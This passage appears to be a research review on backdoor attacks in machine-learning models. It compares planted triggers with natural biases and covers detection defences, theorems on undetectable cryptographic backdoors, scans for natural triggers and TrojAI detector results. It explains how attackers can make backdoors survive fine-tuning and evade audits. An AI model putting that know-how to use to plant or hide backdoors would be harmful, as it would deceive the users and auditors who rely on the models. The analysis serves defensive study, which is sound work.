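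More data overwrites a bias only if the data contradict it. In a similar result with photographs of objects, Wang and Russakovsky found that when the target data strongly linked objects to gender, increasing the number of images from 1,000 to 10,000 widened the difference between the gender model and the control.

Full fine-tuning on balanced data may not be enough to remove bias. *SWiFT* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce bias in trained models, reports inconsistent results from this approach. Retraining only the last layer generally left less bias than the full fine-tuning methods in the comparison, although accuracy was sometimes poor. Wang and Russakovsky cite similar work by Kirichenko and colleagues, who overcame spurious correlations by retraining only the last layer, in one case with all 130,216 CelebA training images.

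These results show that freezing a model's features does not always preserve a bias and unfreezing them does not always remove it. A new last layer can ignore the suspect feature if the source model represents it separately from the information the task needs. If the two are mixed, full fine-tuning can change the features, but it can also overfit a small balanced dataset. Retraining the last layer on de-biased data only partly worked for the yellow square, which suggests that the backdoored network had mixed the square with the features for the target classes.

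### The experiments use different measures

The claim that planted and natural behaviours are alike rests largely on Salman and colleagues, who measured the two in ways that can't be compared directly. They report attack success rate for the yellow square, the distribution of predictions for the mesh and the tennis ball, and differences in accuracy for people and gender.

Suppose a model correctly classifies 10,000 test images, 1,000 in each of ten classes, and an overlay then makes it label 40% of the non-bird images as "bird". That produces 3,600 errors, so the ASR is 36%. The share of images labelled "bird" rises from 10% to 46%. If the same number of errors were spread evenly, with each class losing 360 images and gaining 360, the ASR would still be 36%, but each class would keep 10% of the predictions.

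At most 10% of the images are birds, so a skewed distribution shows that the model is making errors. The yellow square may only have confused the adapted models, while the mesh steered them towards a particular answer. That would be a real difference between the planted and natural behaviours, but the published comparison could not detect it because the ASR alone can't separate the two cases.

Gender is even more difficult to test because no simple overlay turns a photograph of a woman into an otherwise identical photograph of a man, so Salman and colleagues had to compare accuracy on different photographs. Some of these may just be harder to classify, which the balanced source model helps correct for.

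Averaging accuracy across groups can also hide a bias. Suppose a biased model is 90% accurate on old men and young women, and 70% accurate on young men and old women. With equal numbers in each group, accuracy is 80% for both genders, even though it differs by 20 points between men and women of the same age group. *From Global to Local* (2025), a paper on social bias in CLIP models, defines one kind of bias as unequal performance between demographic groups, and another as a spurious association between a group and certain outputs. In the example above, the association is strong even though overall performance is equal for men and women.

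The problem is easy to fix, at least for the square and the mesh. Both are overlays, so researchers could compute the ASR and the distribution of predictions for each on the same adapted models and test images, then compare the results with those from a clean source.

### The attacker's label does not survive a new last layer

In the experiments on image classifiers, the new last layer has new labels, so the results show that the model inherits sensitivity to a trigger, but not that it still produces the outcome the attacker chose.

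This makes planted and natural behaviours more alike after adaptation than before it. In both cases, a pattern disturbs the new classifier in a way that depends on the target task. An attacker could try the pattern on the adapted model to find out which label it tends to produce, but could do the same with the mesh, which nobody planted.

When users keep the output layer, an attacker can still get exactly the intended result. A language model trained to give a particular refusal in response to a trigger can still give it after fine-tuning, because the output layer still produces the same words. Natural biases in language models can also keep their direction, as the preferences in reward models do, but nobody chose that direction to serve a purpose. Evidence from image classifiers with new last layers therefore doesn't show that backdoors and natural biases are alike in this setting.

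### What an attacker can add

The most important difference is that an attacker can design a behaviour to survive. Salman and colleagues point out that an attacker could choose a feature orthogonal to the target data. Some backdoors optimised to persist kept an attack success rate near 100% when the rate for simpler ones fell almost to zero.

Nobody designs a natural bias to survive transfer, but a large source model may have thousands of natural biases, and some of them will involve features that a given target dataset lacks. The average natural bias is probably less persistent than a well-designed backdoor, but someone who searched the adapted model for the most persistent ones might find one that survived just as well.

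The remedy is also hard to apply in both cases, for different reasons. With a planted trigger, the obstacle is finding the feature. A user who knows what a planted square looks like can paste it onto target images in minutes, but the attacker has good reason to keep it secret. With a natural bias, the obstacle is often getting suitable data. A user can guess that gender might bias a model for judging age, but correcting this takes more photographs of the right people, or reweighting, which worked less well in Wang and Russakovsky's experiment.

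### A matched experiment

To find out whether planted and natural responses behave alike, researchers would need to give them the same feature, size, frequency and correlation with the label. One way would be to collect photographs of animals, some of which happen to show a tennis ball, mostly with dogs. The researchers could then make three versions of the source dataset:

- **Natural:** the original photographs, with real balls.
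- **Planted:** the same photographs, but with each ball digitally erased and a ball from another picture pasted in the same place at the same size.
- **Control:** the same photographs with the balls erased and nothing pasted in.

The labels and backgrounds are the same in all three versions, so a cue such as grass behind a dog can't give one version an advantage. Erasing an object may leave visible traces, so the researchers could also erase and refill a ball-sized patch of background in each original photograph to keep such traces from distinguishing the versions.

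They would train several source models on each version and adapt them to a new task, with frozen features and with full fine-tuning. One target dataset would contain no balls, and another would have balls spread evenly across the classes. The test images should include real balls as well as pasted ones, because pasted balls alone would favour the planted version. For every model, the researchers would report the ASR, the distribution of predictions and the accuracy without the ball, before and after adaptation.

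Equal frequency doesn't guarantee that the networks learn the two versions equally well. Pasted balls may look more uniform, which would make them easier to learn. Wang and Russakovsky check for this by training a model on data in which two attributes always occur together, then testing it on all four combinations to see which attribute it learned better. They repeat this with one attribute reversed. Here, the researchers could compare real balls with dogs, and pasted balls with dogs, and adjust the pasted balls until the two results matched.

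The number of source models matters more than the number of test images, because two models trained on the same data can differ by chance. Suppose the ASR after adaptation has a standard deviation of 3 points between source models. With ten models each for the planted and natural versions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the versions would be about 3 points either way, so a difference of 10 points would be clear but one of 2 points would not.

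If the gradient equations describe the whole mechanism, the natural and planted versions should survive equally well once the networks learn them equally well. If the pasted balls still survived better, some property of the artificial pattern other than its size, frequency and correlation would matter, and results from planted triggers would be a poor guide to natural biases. Testing a fourth version, with a pattern optimised to persist, would show how much an attacker gains from that optimisation.

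Even this experiment varies how the ball got into the picture, not anyone's intentions. An attacker could create the correlation just by choosing which unaltered photographs to include. If an innocent collector happened to choose the same ones, the two datasets would produce the same model, given the same training procedure and random seed.

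## Is there a principled difference between a trigger and a feature?

If an innocent collector and an attacker would choose the same photographs, no one can tell from the dataset which of them made the selection. Khaddaj and colleagues argue more broadly that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is just another feature of the dataset, so detecting backdoors in general is an ill-defined task. Their argument also covers attackers who alter the data.

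### Triggers as features

Many defences treat backdoored training examples as outliers. The idea comes from robust statistics, which studies how to learn from data that an adversary has partly corrupted. Its guarantees depend on knowing something about the clean data. For example, a reading of 50 is suspicious if we know that clean readings cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs. ImageNet contains many rare objects that correlate with particular labels, and nearly all of them occur there naturally.

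Khaddaj and colleagues support the argument with two demonstrations. In the first, they planted a backdoor by pasting hats onto correctly labelled cat pictures. The results are fairly realistic, and hats also occur in the original data, so it isn't obvious that a detector should flag the altered pictures.

The second example is the tennis ball, which works as a trigger on an ImageNet classifier trained without any poisoning. Khaddaj and colleagues also cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on CIFAR-10 classifiers. A definition of "backdoor" based only on the model's behaviour would include the tennis ball as well as the hat.

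### What existing defences assume

If the argument is right, any defence that works must rely on some assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues find four in the literature.

| Assumption | How a defence uses it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored and clean examples have different internal features | It looks for outliers among the features | An attacker who knows the defence designs examples that blend in |
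| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small size | It searches for patterns of that form | The attacker uses something else, such as a hat |
| Backdoored examples don't improve accuracy on clean data | It removes examples that don't fit with the rest | Correctly labelled examples can be useful as well as poisoned |
| The features needed for good accuracy each appear in more examples than the attacker can alter | It trains separate models on parts of the data and combines their answers | Accurate models also need features that appear in only a few examples |

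The last approach can guarantee a result against every attack up to a certain size. Suppose a defender divides 50,000 images among 250 models and has them vote. Each altered image affects one model, so it can narrow the winner's lead by at most two votes. A lead of 41 votes is therefore safe against 20 altered images. But each model learns from only 200 images, which is why such guarantees come with lower accuracy.

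### Measuring the strength of a feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as a function $\phi$ that equals 1 if an input has some property and 0 otherwise. The feature's support, $\Phi(S)$, is the set of examples in the training set $S$ that have the property.

Let $f(z; S')$ be the margin on example $z$ after training on a subset $S'$. The margin is the model's score for the label that $z$ has in the dataset, minus its highest score for any other label. The output function of the feature is

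$$g_\phi(k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,f(z; S') \;\middle|\; |\Phi(S')| = k,\; z \notin S'\,\right],$$

where the average is over examples $z$ with the feature and over random subsets that contain exactly $k$ such examples but not $z$ itself. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more example:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

Suppose six training images contain a trigger and have the attacker's label, "dog", while six others contain grass and have ordinary labels. The output functions might look like this:

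| $k$ | Trigger: $g(k)$ | Trigger: $s(k)$ | Grass: $g(k)$ | Grass: $s(k)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 4.0 | | 2.5 | |

Without any triggered images in its training data, the model doesn't classify a triggered horse as a dog, so the margin for "dog" is negative. Adding two triggered images to the training data is enough to change that classification. Grass matters much less because the model can recognise pictures with grass by other means.

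The formal assumption compares features at one point on this curve. If $p$ training examples contain the trigger and each subset contains a fraction $\alpha$ of the training set, the trigger must be stronger at $k = \alpha p$ than every other feature with $p$ examples. Khaddaj and colleagues justify this by the attack's success, which means the margin must start low and end high, so it has to rise quickly somewhere. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to look for the planted one instead.

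This justification has a gap, because a curve that is steep somewhere may still be flat at $\alpha p$. In the example, subsets with half the data contain three triggered images on average, and the trigger is stronger than grass (0.5 against 0.1). Subsets with two thirds of the data contain four on average, and the trigger's strength is zero.

#### An estimate from 100,000 models

To measure these curves on real data, Khaddaj and colleagues put a small red square on 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and relabelled them all as one class. They then trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the dataset, and grouped the models by the number of triggered images in their training half. The average margin on triggered images rose steadily with that number, while the margin on clean images stayed flat.

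The 1% is 500 images, so a random half contains about 250 of them, and rarely fewer than 200 or more than 300. The estimate therefore covers the part of the curve that the assumption is about, but not the curve's beginning or end.

### Searching for the strongest feature

A defender doesn't know which feature to measure, and can't test every possible group of training images. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore approximate training with a linear formula called a datamodel. For each example $z$, it gives every training example $i$ a weight $w_{z,i}$, and the margin on $z$ is roughly the sum of the weights of the examples in the training subset. The strength of a feature is then approximately

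$$s_\phi \approx \underset{z \in \Phi}{\text{mean}}\left(\underset{i \in \Phi}{\text{mean}}\; w_{z,i} \;-\; \underset{i \notin \Phi}{\text{mean}}\; w_{z,i}\right).$$

A feature is strong if examples that share it raise one another's margins more than other examples do. If a triggered image adds 0.050 on average to the margin of another triggered image, and a clean image adds 0.001, the trigger's strength is about 0.049.

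Khaddaj and colleagues prove that if the backdoor is the strongest feature by a wide enough margin, and the datamodel is accurate enough, the group of $p$ images with the highest strength consists of exactly the backdoored ones. But finding that group exactly is computationally intractable in general, and the defender doesn't know $p$. Their algorithm starts with a random group and repeatedly makes the swap that most improves the total. It does this 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120. Images that often end up in the final groups get high scores. The defender deletes the 10% of images with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

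They tested this on eight CIFAR-10 attacks, some with triggers as small as a single pixel. The attack success rate (ASR) here counts only predictions of the attacker's class. The table also includes Inverse Self-Paced Learning, the strongest of the four earlier defences compared, which relies on the assumption about clean accuracy.

| Labels of the triggered images | Share of images altered | ASR without defence | Inverse Self-Paced Learning | Strongest-feature defence |
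|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1.5% | 87.9% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Wrong | 5% | 96.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Wrong | 1.5% | 50.5% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Wrong | 5% | 99.2% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Right, with images also distorted to mislead a classifier | 1.5% | 15.7% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Right, with the same kind of distortion | 5% | 58.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Right, without distortion | 5% | 26.1% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| Right, without distortion | 10% | 50.6% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

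The new defence reduced the attack success rate to below 4% in all eight cases, although the text describes the result as low in only seven. It lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 points. The older defence did slightly better on six of the attacks but much worse on the other two. Those two use undistorted images with correct labels, which probably help the model on clean data, contrary to what the older defence assumes.

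#### Where the method fails

In the second attack in the table, the assumption failed at first. Khaddaj and colleagues found that the estimated strength ranked a random backdoored image above a random clean one only 61% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. They had trained on half the training set, which included about 1,250 triggered images. These were enough for the model to learn the trigger, so one more made no difference, as at $k = 4$ in the example. Training on 30% of the data instead raised the 61% to 99%.

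The researchers could diagnose the problem because they knew which images they had altered. A real defender would not know this and would have to try several subset sizes. Each set of 100,000 models took about a day on 16 graphics processors, even though CIFAR-10 images are tiny.

The algorithm also ranks images without checking whether anyone attacked the dataset, so it would delete 10% of an untouched dataset too. When an attacker has altered 1.5% of CIFAR-10, or 750 images, at least 4,250 of the 5,000 deleted images are unaltered. A strong natural feature could also get high scores, which is consistent with the theory, because a feature's strength doesn't depend on its origin.

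### How far the argument reaches

The definitions and the algorithm both require the training data. Someone who has only the weights can't retrain the model on subsets, so they can't compute a feature's strength or delete suspicious images. The tennis ball example applies to a finished model, and it shows that a working trigger alone doesn't prove an attack. But planted and natural triggers may still differ in other ways that are visible in the weights.

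The demonstrations are examples and do not prove that distinguishing a trigger from a feature is impossible. Khaddaj and colleagues did not run any detector on the hat pictures, and the pasted hats may have edges or lighting that reveal the editing. They suggest that more careful editing would make the pictures look unmodified, which is plausible but untested.

Attackers also seldom have a reason to imitate weak natural features. When 5% of the images were altered, the attack success rate was 96% to 99% with wrong labels and 26% to 59% with correct ones. The comparison is rough because the experiments used more than one kind of trigger, but it suggests that subtler attacks succeed less often. A common object such as a hat has another disadvantage as a trigger: ordinary users would set off the backdoor by accident and might notice the errors.

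Most attackers would therefore prefer a rare pattern with a strong effect, which may be why planted backdoors in language models show regularities that detectors can measure. These regularities are useful evidence, but they depend on attackers' habits, and an attacker who expects an audit may accept a weaker backdoor to avoid them. Strong effects also occur without an attack, since ordinary models have what *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) calls inherent backdoors.

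### A theorem about universal detectors

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) provides the theorem that these examples lack. In its setup, a detector uses a model's weights and some clean examples to determine whether an attacker replaced part of the training data. A universal detector must work for every pair of clean and altered distributions that differ by at least a set amount.

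If there are infinitely many possible examples, any such detector does no better than a coin toss against at least one pair, even if it also has the training data and an exact description of the clean distribution. The result also applies to auditors who have only the weights, because weights computed from a dataset contain no more information about it than the dataset itself.

A small example shows why detection is hard. Suppose clean examples are drawn evenly from a million pictures, and an attacker replaces the whole dataset with draws from a secret thousand of them. Every picture in the poisoned dataset could also occur in clean data. The only clue is that pictures start to repeat sooner, typically after about 40 draws instead of about 1,200. For an error rate of at most 10%, Pichler and colleagues' bound for this case is also 40 examples. With the same settings and images the size of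 CIFAR-10's, the bound exceeds $10^{3697}$ examples.

The theorem covers the worst case over all conceivable distributions, but photographs are far from arbitrary. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can still work in specific scenarios. They conclude that a detector must make assumptions about the attack or the data, as Khaddaj and colleagues also argue.

The theorem also doesn't require the altered data to produce a working trigger, so the attacker's thousand pictures might have no useful effect on the model. A successful backdoor has to change what the model learns, and a detector might exploit that change. Pichler and colleagues give a toy example of an attack that shifts a classifier's decision boundary without being detected, but this attacker knows which statistic the detector checks.

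### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) give a stronger result for finished models in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They consider a malicious trainer who keeps a secret key, which lets the trainer slightly change any input so that the classifier gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

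| Models covered | What the auditor can examine | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Only the model's answers to chosen inputs | One-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) |
| Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | Weights, architecture and training data | Certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard |
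| Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron | Weights, architecture and training data | It is hard to find a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network |

The result for any classifier does not guarantee that the weights look normal, so someone reading them might notice the added computation. But without the key, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even given the weights. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that acts as a trigger, would therefore fail to find this backdoor's trigger.

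Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a trainer can rewrite any network, adding one layer, so that gradient descent never changes its weights. A backdoor in such a network would survive any amount of fine-tuning. But a user who tried to adapt the whole network would probably notice that it wasn't learning anything.

For the two kinds of one-layer network, the trainer can use the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers. An attacker can then activate the backdoor by adding the same secret pattern to any input, so the pattern is a trigger in the ordinary sense. The hidden layer in these networks stays random, and training adjusts only the layer after it. The proofs don't cover modern image classifiers and language models, because training adjusts all their layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether these backdoors could survive further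 gradient descent.

#### Deep networks with a random first layer

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends undetectability to some deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. The secret is a pattern that the trainer can add to any input while hardly changing the output, whereas an ordinary trigger causes a wrong answer.

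With enough compression, the honest and backdoored weights have nearly the same distribution. If the total variation distance between them is 0.01, someone with unlimited computing power could guess whether a set of weights is backdoored with at most 50.5% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret can efficiently find a pair of inputs with this property.

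Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such pairs, but nobody knows where they are. The malicious trainer's advantage is knowing where to find this weakness. The weights of these networks offer almost no basis for distinguishing planted weaknesses from natural ones.

Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the lattice-based backdoor from 2022. Someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that are more effective than those the key provides. Because the backdoor is undetectable, the same method must also work on honestly trained models; otherwise it could be used to distinguish them from backdoored ones. The backdoor therefore gives its owner little that an attacker couldn't get from a clean model.

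#### Poisoned labels are harder to hide

Many attackers poison training data but do not control the trainer's random numbers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on what these attackers can hide if the rule for recognising a trigger enters training only through the labels. If a model can learn the rule from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with the same number of examples can recover it by repeating the training.

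Kaneko tested this by fine-tuning four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on sequences of 16 numbers. When the secret rule depended on one position in the sequence, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on secret weights for all 16 positions, both accuracies stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing.

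This result concerns reconstructing a rule from labelled examples, not detecting that a backdoor exists. An auditor who has never seen the trigger in use doesn't have those examples. Kaneko also tried to obtain them by trigger inversion, for backdoors that needed several text strings to appear together. This worked with up to eight strings, but with ten, most runs failed to recover the rule from 10,000 examples. The proof doesn't cover the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, because those enter through random numbers or direct changes to the model.

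### Intent as a fact about history

A planted trigger and a natural feature have different origins, even if no test can tell them apart. An archive of the original photographs would show whether someone had pasted hats onto cat pictures before training, even if the edited pictures looked natural and the weights contained no trace of the editing.

Proving that someone altered the data or the model doesn't prove that they meant harm. Someone might paste hats onto pictures of cats to make a classifier more robust, and mistakenly leave the pictures of dogs unchanged. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a trainer could use their backdoor legitimately, to prove ownership of a model by revealing the secret pattern. An attacker could plant the same pattern in the same weights. Only evidence from outside the model, such as instructions, messages or a record of how the trainer chose the random numbers,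 could distinguish the two cases.

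## What do scanners find in models that nobody poisoned?

Scanners that search for triggers often find them in ordinary models. Tao and colleagues downloaded 56 normally trained models (40 image classifiers, 14 text classifiers and two models that analyse program code) and found at least one working trigger in every one. Their detectors found 315 natural triggers in total. A scanner therefore needs further evidence that someone planted the trigger before it can identify an attack.

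### A search that works on any model

Tao and colleagues' full definition of a backdoor vulnerability has four conditions. The model must classify ordinary inputs accurately. The trigger must make the model output the class the attacker wants, work on most of the inputs the attacker is interested in, and not change how a person would classify those inputs.

A computer can't check the last condition, so they replaced it with a limit on how much the trigger changes the input. This is measured by the number of changed pixels for a patch, and by how far the image's features move for a photo filter. They counted a natural trigger only if it changed the input no more than a planted trigger of the same kind.

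Their detectors use trigger inversion. A patch consists of a mask $m$, which marks the pixels to replace, and a pattern $\delta$, which replaces them. The triggered image is

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot \delta,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. An optimiser then adjusts $m$ and $\delta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x'), y_t) + \lambda k \left(\frac{d}{\beta}\right)^b.$$

The first term falls as the model $f$ becomes more confident in the target class $y_t$. The second penalises the trigger's size $d$ and rises steeply as $d$ approaches the limit $\beta$. With $b = 10$, for example, the penalty at half the limit is about a thousandth of the penalty at the limit. For most kinds of trigger, the search needed only 100 images for a CIFAR-10 model and 300 for an ImageNet model.

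The search doesn't depend on whether anyone poisoned the model. In a VGG16 from the official PyTorch collection, it found a patch that covers 0.9% of the image. With the patch added, the model assigned 93.82% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to one class.

Triggers other than patches also worked. The table shows the highest ASR among the target classes tried for each model, averaged over 20 CIFAR-10 models. ASR here is the share of test images that the model assigns to the target class, which would be about 10% without a trigger.

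| Kind of natural trigger | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| Small patch | 88.3% |
| Faint noise over the whole image | 95.5% |
| Pattern blended into the image | 86.4% |
| Photo filter | 68.0% |
| Half of another picture | 99.95% |
| Slight warping of the image | 31.5% |

Warping is the exception. Tao and colleagues conclude that natural warping triggers don't occur in practice, because such distortions don't happen in the real world. A reliable warping trigger would therefore be better evidence of an attack than a reliable patch trigger.

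Mixed pictures hardly seem to meet the fourth condition. If half of a car photograph shows an aeroplane, a person might reasonably answer "aeroplane", and Tao and colleagues admit that the high success rate is unsurprising. Some text triggers raise a similar doubt. For example, adding "compelling refreshing refreshing" to a negative film review gets it classified as positive. A person would still see that the reviewer disliked the film, but a sentiment classifier is supposed to respond to praise.

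Older scanners found far fewer natural triggers in the same models. Neural Cleanse found 24, ABS found 53 and DualTanh found 65. These were all patches, whereas Tao and colleagues also searched for filters, blends and other changes, which explains part of the gap. Their figure of 315 counts successful searches, so it depends on how many target classes they tried and does not estimate how many triggers the models contain.

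### Where the triggers come from

Tao and colleagues think the training data are the main cause. They optimised four triggers to work on three CIFAR-10 models at once, then tried them on models with other architectures. Most kept an attack success rate above 70%. One that changed the style of the whole image was weaker, but it still worked on around half of the test images in the worst cases. They suspect that different networks learn the same superficial features from the same dataset.

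Architecture and training settings mattered less. Triggers built on two models from one architecture family generally worked better within that family than outside it. Training with smaller batches reduced ASR by about 20%, but the triggers still worked on roughly half the images or more. Changing the learning rate, the weight decay or the number of passes through the data had little effect.

These results fit the explanation but don't establish it. All the models in the first test were trained on the same dataset, so the test can't show that different data would have prevented the triggers. A more direct test would be to train one architecture on two datasets with the same classes and check whether a trigger found on one model works on the other.

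#### Adversarial patches under another name?

Tao and colleagues accept that these triggers resemble universal adversarial perturbations, which researchers already knew how to construct. But they argue that the concept is too narrow to cover visible patches, warped images or mixed pictures, because a universal adversarial perturbation has no chosen target class and must be too faint to notice.

This shows that their category is broader, but not that its patches have a different cause. The four conditions don't separate learned associations from patterns that only an optimiser would produce. The words of praise probably exploit a learned association. Tao and colleagues don't identify any feature of ImageNet photographs that the VGG16 patch imitates.

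The distinction matters more for repairing a model than for scanning it. Better data might correct a learned association but do nothing about a pattern the optimiser produced, while a trigger-inversion scanner gives the same warning for both.

#### A possible difference between planted and natural triggers

Defences against planted triggers often failed on natural ones. STRIP, for example, blends a suspect input with many clean images and flags it if the model keeps giving the same answer, because a planted trigger tends to dominate the blend. When Tao and colleagues applied STRIP to natural patches that worked on every class, it missed at least 20% of the triggered images in 17 of 20 ImageNet models. They think the natural patches exploit ordinary learned features, which get lost among those of the clean images.

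They present this as a weakness of the defence, but it also suggests a way to tell planted triggers from natural ones. An auditor could recover a trigger by inversion, blend triggered images with clean ones, and see whether the trigger still dominates. This method would first need testing on planted and natural triggers of equal strength, because a weak planted trigger might also fail to dominate.

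### Removing both kinds

Tao and colleagues also tried model hardening, which repeatedly searches for triggers during retraining and teaches the model to classify triggered images correctly. They hardened one CIFAR-10 model against patches, and separately against triggers that change the image's features.

| Version of the model | Clean accuracy | ASR of patches | ASR of photo filters | ASR of sunrise-style changes | ASR of half-pictures |
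|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.07% | 94.99% | 47.56% | 89.87% | 100% |
| Hardened against patches | 91.04% | 26.93% | 35.93% | 73.28% | 100% |
| Hardened against feature changes | 92.02% | 82.12% | 0.00% | 35.83% | 100% |

Each version improved most against the kind of trigger it had trained on. Neither helped against half-pictures, perhaps because a model that can recognise an aeroplane will always respond to half of one. Tao and colleagues report that hardening reduced accuracy by less than two points, but hardening against patches reduced it by 2.03.

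In *Training with More Confidence*, Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent both kinds of trigger during the original training. They start from the fact that a patch sets certain pixels to fixed values, so all images with that patch lie on one flat slice of the space of possible images. For example, if an input has three numbers and the trigger sets the third to 5, every triggered input lies on the plane where that number is 5. A backdoor that always works gives every input on the slice the same label.

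They argue that networks can learn such a slice because some neurons behave almost linearly. Their method, NONE, looks for those neurons during training, deletes the examples that produce unusual values in them, resets the neurons and continues training.

The method worked much better on planted triggers. Their average ASR fell from 93.34% to 1.91%, while the average for natural triggers fell only from about 71% to 41%, a factor of 1.75. Size doesn't seem to explain the gap. The natural triggers covered 2% to 12% of the image, and a planted patch covering about 8% had an ASR of only 5% after NONE. (Much larger planted patches did defeat the method. One that covered 39% of the image kept an ASR of 99.8%.)

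However, the two tests may not be equally hard. A planted trigger is fixed before training, so the defence succeeds if it blocks that one pattern. An attacker looking for a natural trigger can search the finished model, and if training has removed one weakness, the search may find another.

### Clean models that misled TrojAI's detectors

TrojAI, the US government programme on backdoor detection, tested several teams' detectors on collections of clean and poisoned models. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory took each team's best detector and identified the clean models that at least half of these detectors misjudged. Across the first twelve rounds, these made up 126 of 1,730 clean models, or 7.3%. The share was 4% to 14% in nine of the rounds and 1% to 3% in the other three.

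The researchers call these models "candidates" for natural vulnerabilities. When a detector wrongly flags a clean model as poisoned, the result doesn't show whether the detector found a real weakness or the model simply differs from those used to build the detector.

To find out what the candidates had in common, the researchers compared their training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of clean models. In rounds 4 and 5, candidates tended to have stronger adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to fool it. In round 5, half of the candidates also came from one of the 11 datasets, a set of grocery reviews. These trends did not appear in every round, and many models with the same settings were not candidates. The researchers also tested each setting separately at the 95% level, so about one irrelevant setting in 20 would look significant by chance.

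The link with adversarial training is a good reason to treat the TrojAI candidates as only candidates. Tao and colleagues tested five adversarially trained ImageNet models and found that the training tends to reduce natural triggers, but not consistently. With the strongest training, a patch had to exceed their size limit to work, and clean accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.1%. For triggers that change the image's features, ASR fell to 20% at one strength but was 60% at a higher one. If adversarial training usually makes natural triggers harder to find, the TrojAI candidates may not contain more of them than other clean models. The TrojAI researchers also found that poisoned models were harder to detect when adversarial training had been used, so the training may just make detectors less reliable in general.

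#### Testing the traffic-sign models with patches

The researchers then looked for natural triggers directly in the traffic-sign classifiers from round 11. They optimised patches to make each model mistake one sign for another, and rendered the images with effects such as rain and fog, as in the original training. The smallest patches on the signs covered 5% to 15% of the sign, similar in size to the planted triggers.

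Clean and poisoned models were about equally vulnerable on average, but some poisoned models had unusually high success rates. Many of these patches had rediscovered the planted backdoor. Among the patches with an ASR above 80% on poisoned models, the researchers looked at those that started from a sign with a planted trigger. In 73% of cases, the patch produced the same wrong label as the planted trigger. Apart from patches that matched a planted trigger's labels, none of the small patches on signs seems to have exceeded 80%, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time. (The sentence that gives this limit appears to be missing a "not".)

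The optimised patches had the highest ASR at every size, so covering part of the sign was not enough to explain the effect. Small patches containing random noise or an unfamiliar sign almost always had an ASR below 10%, though black patches sometimes did better.

The researchers conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack, and that natural vulnerabilities don't appear to have distorted the programme's results. The first conclusion fits their data, although the VGG16 patch shows that a natural trigger can exceed 90% in other models. Tao and colleagues added their patch directly to the finished image, whereas the TrojAI patches had to work despite simulated weather, and the traffic-sign models had some adversarial training.

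The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker. In round 11, only one of the 108 clean models was misjudged by at least half of the detectors, so the researchers couldn't test whether more vulnerable models cause more false alarms. Round 5, which had 36 such models, would have been a better round to test.

#### Vulnerabilities in ordinary attributes

Some natural vulnerabilities involve real features of a scene rather than a patch. If schools in satellite photographs often have football pitches and military bases rarely do, a classifier may label a base with a pitch as a school. Someone who wanted to hide a base could therefore build a pitch there.

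The researchers proposed a score for such weaknesses. It compares a model's error rate on images of one class that have an attribute, $p$, with its error rate on images of the same class that lack it, $p'$:

$$S = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}},$$

where $n$ and $n'$ are the numbers of images and $p^*$ is the error rate in both groups together. They applied it to a classifier with 67% accuracy on satellite photographs of about 60 kinds of site. For military facilities, the error rate in pictures taken between 8:00 and 9:00 differed from the rate at other times with a score of −14.3.

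A difference with a large score is probably real, but it may still be small. With error rates of 35% and 33%, the score is about 3 if each group has 10,000 images and about 15 if each has 250,000. The method also assumes that attributes such as time and location are independent of each other and of the type of site, which is doubtful for satellite photographs. The researchers suggest checking whether models with higher scores cause more false alarms, but they have not yet done so.

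#### Language models

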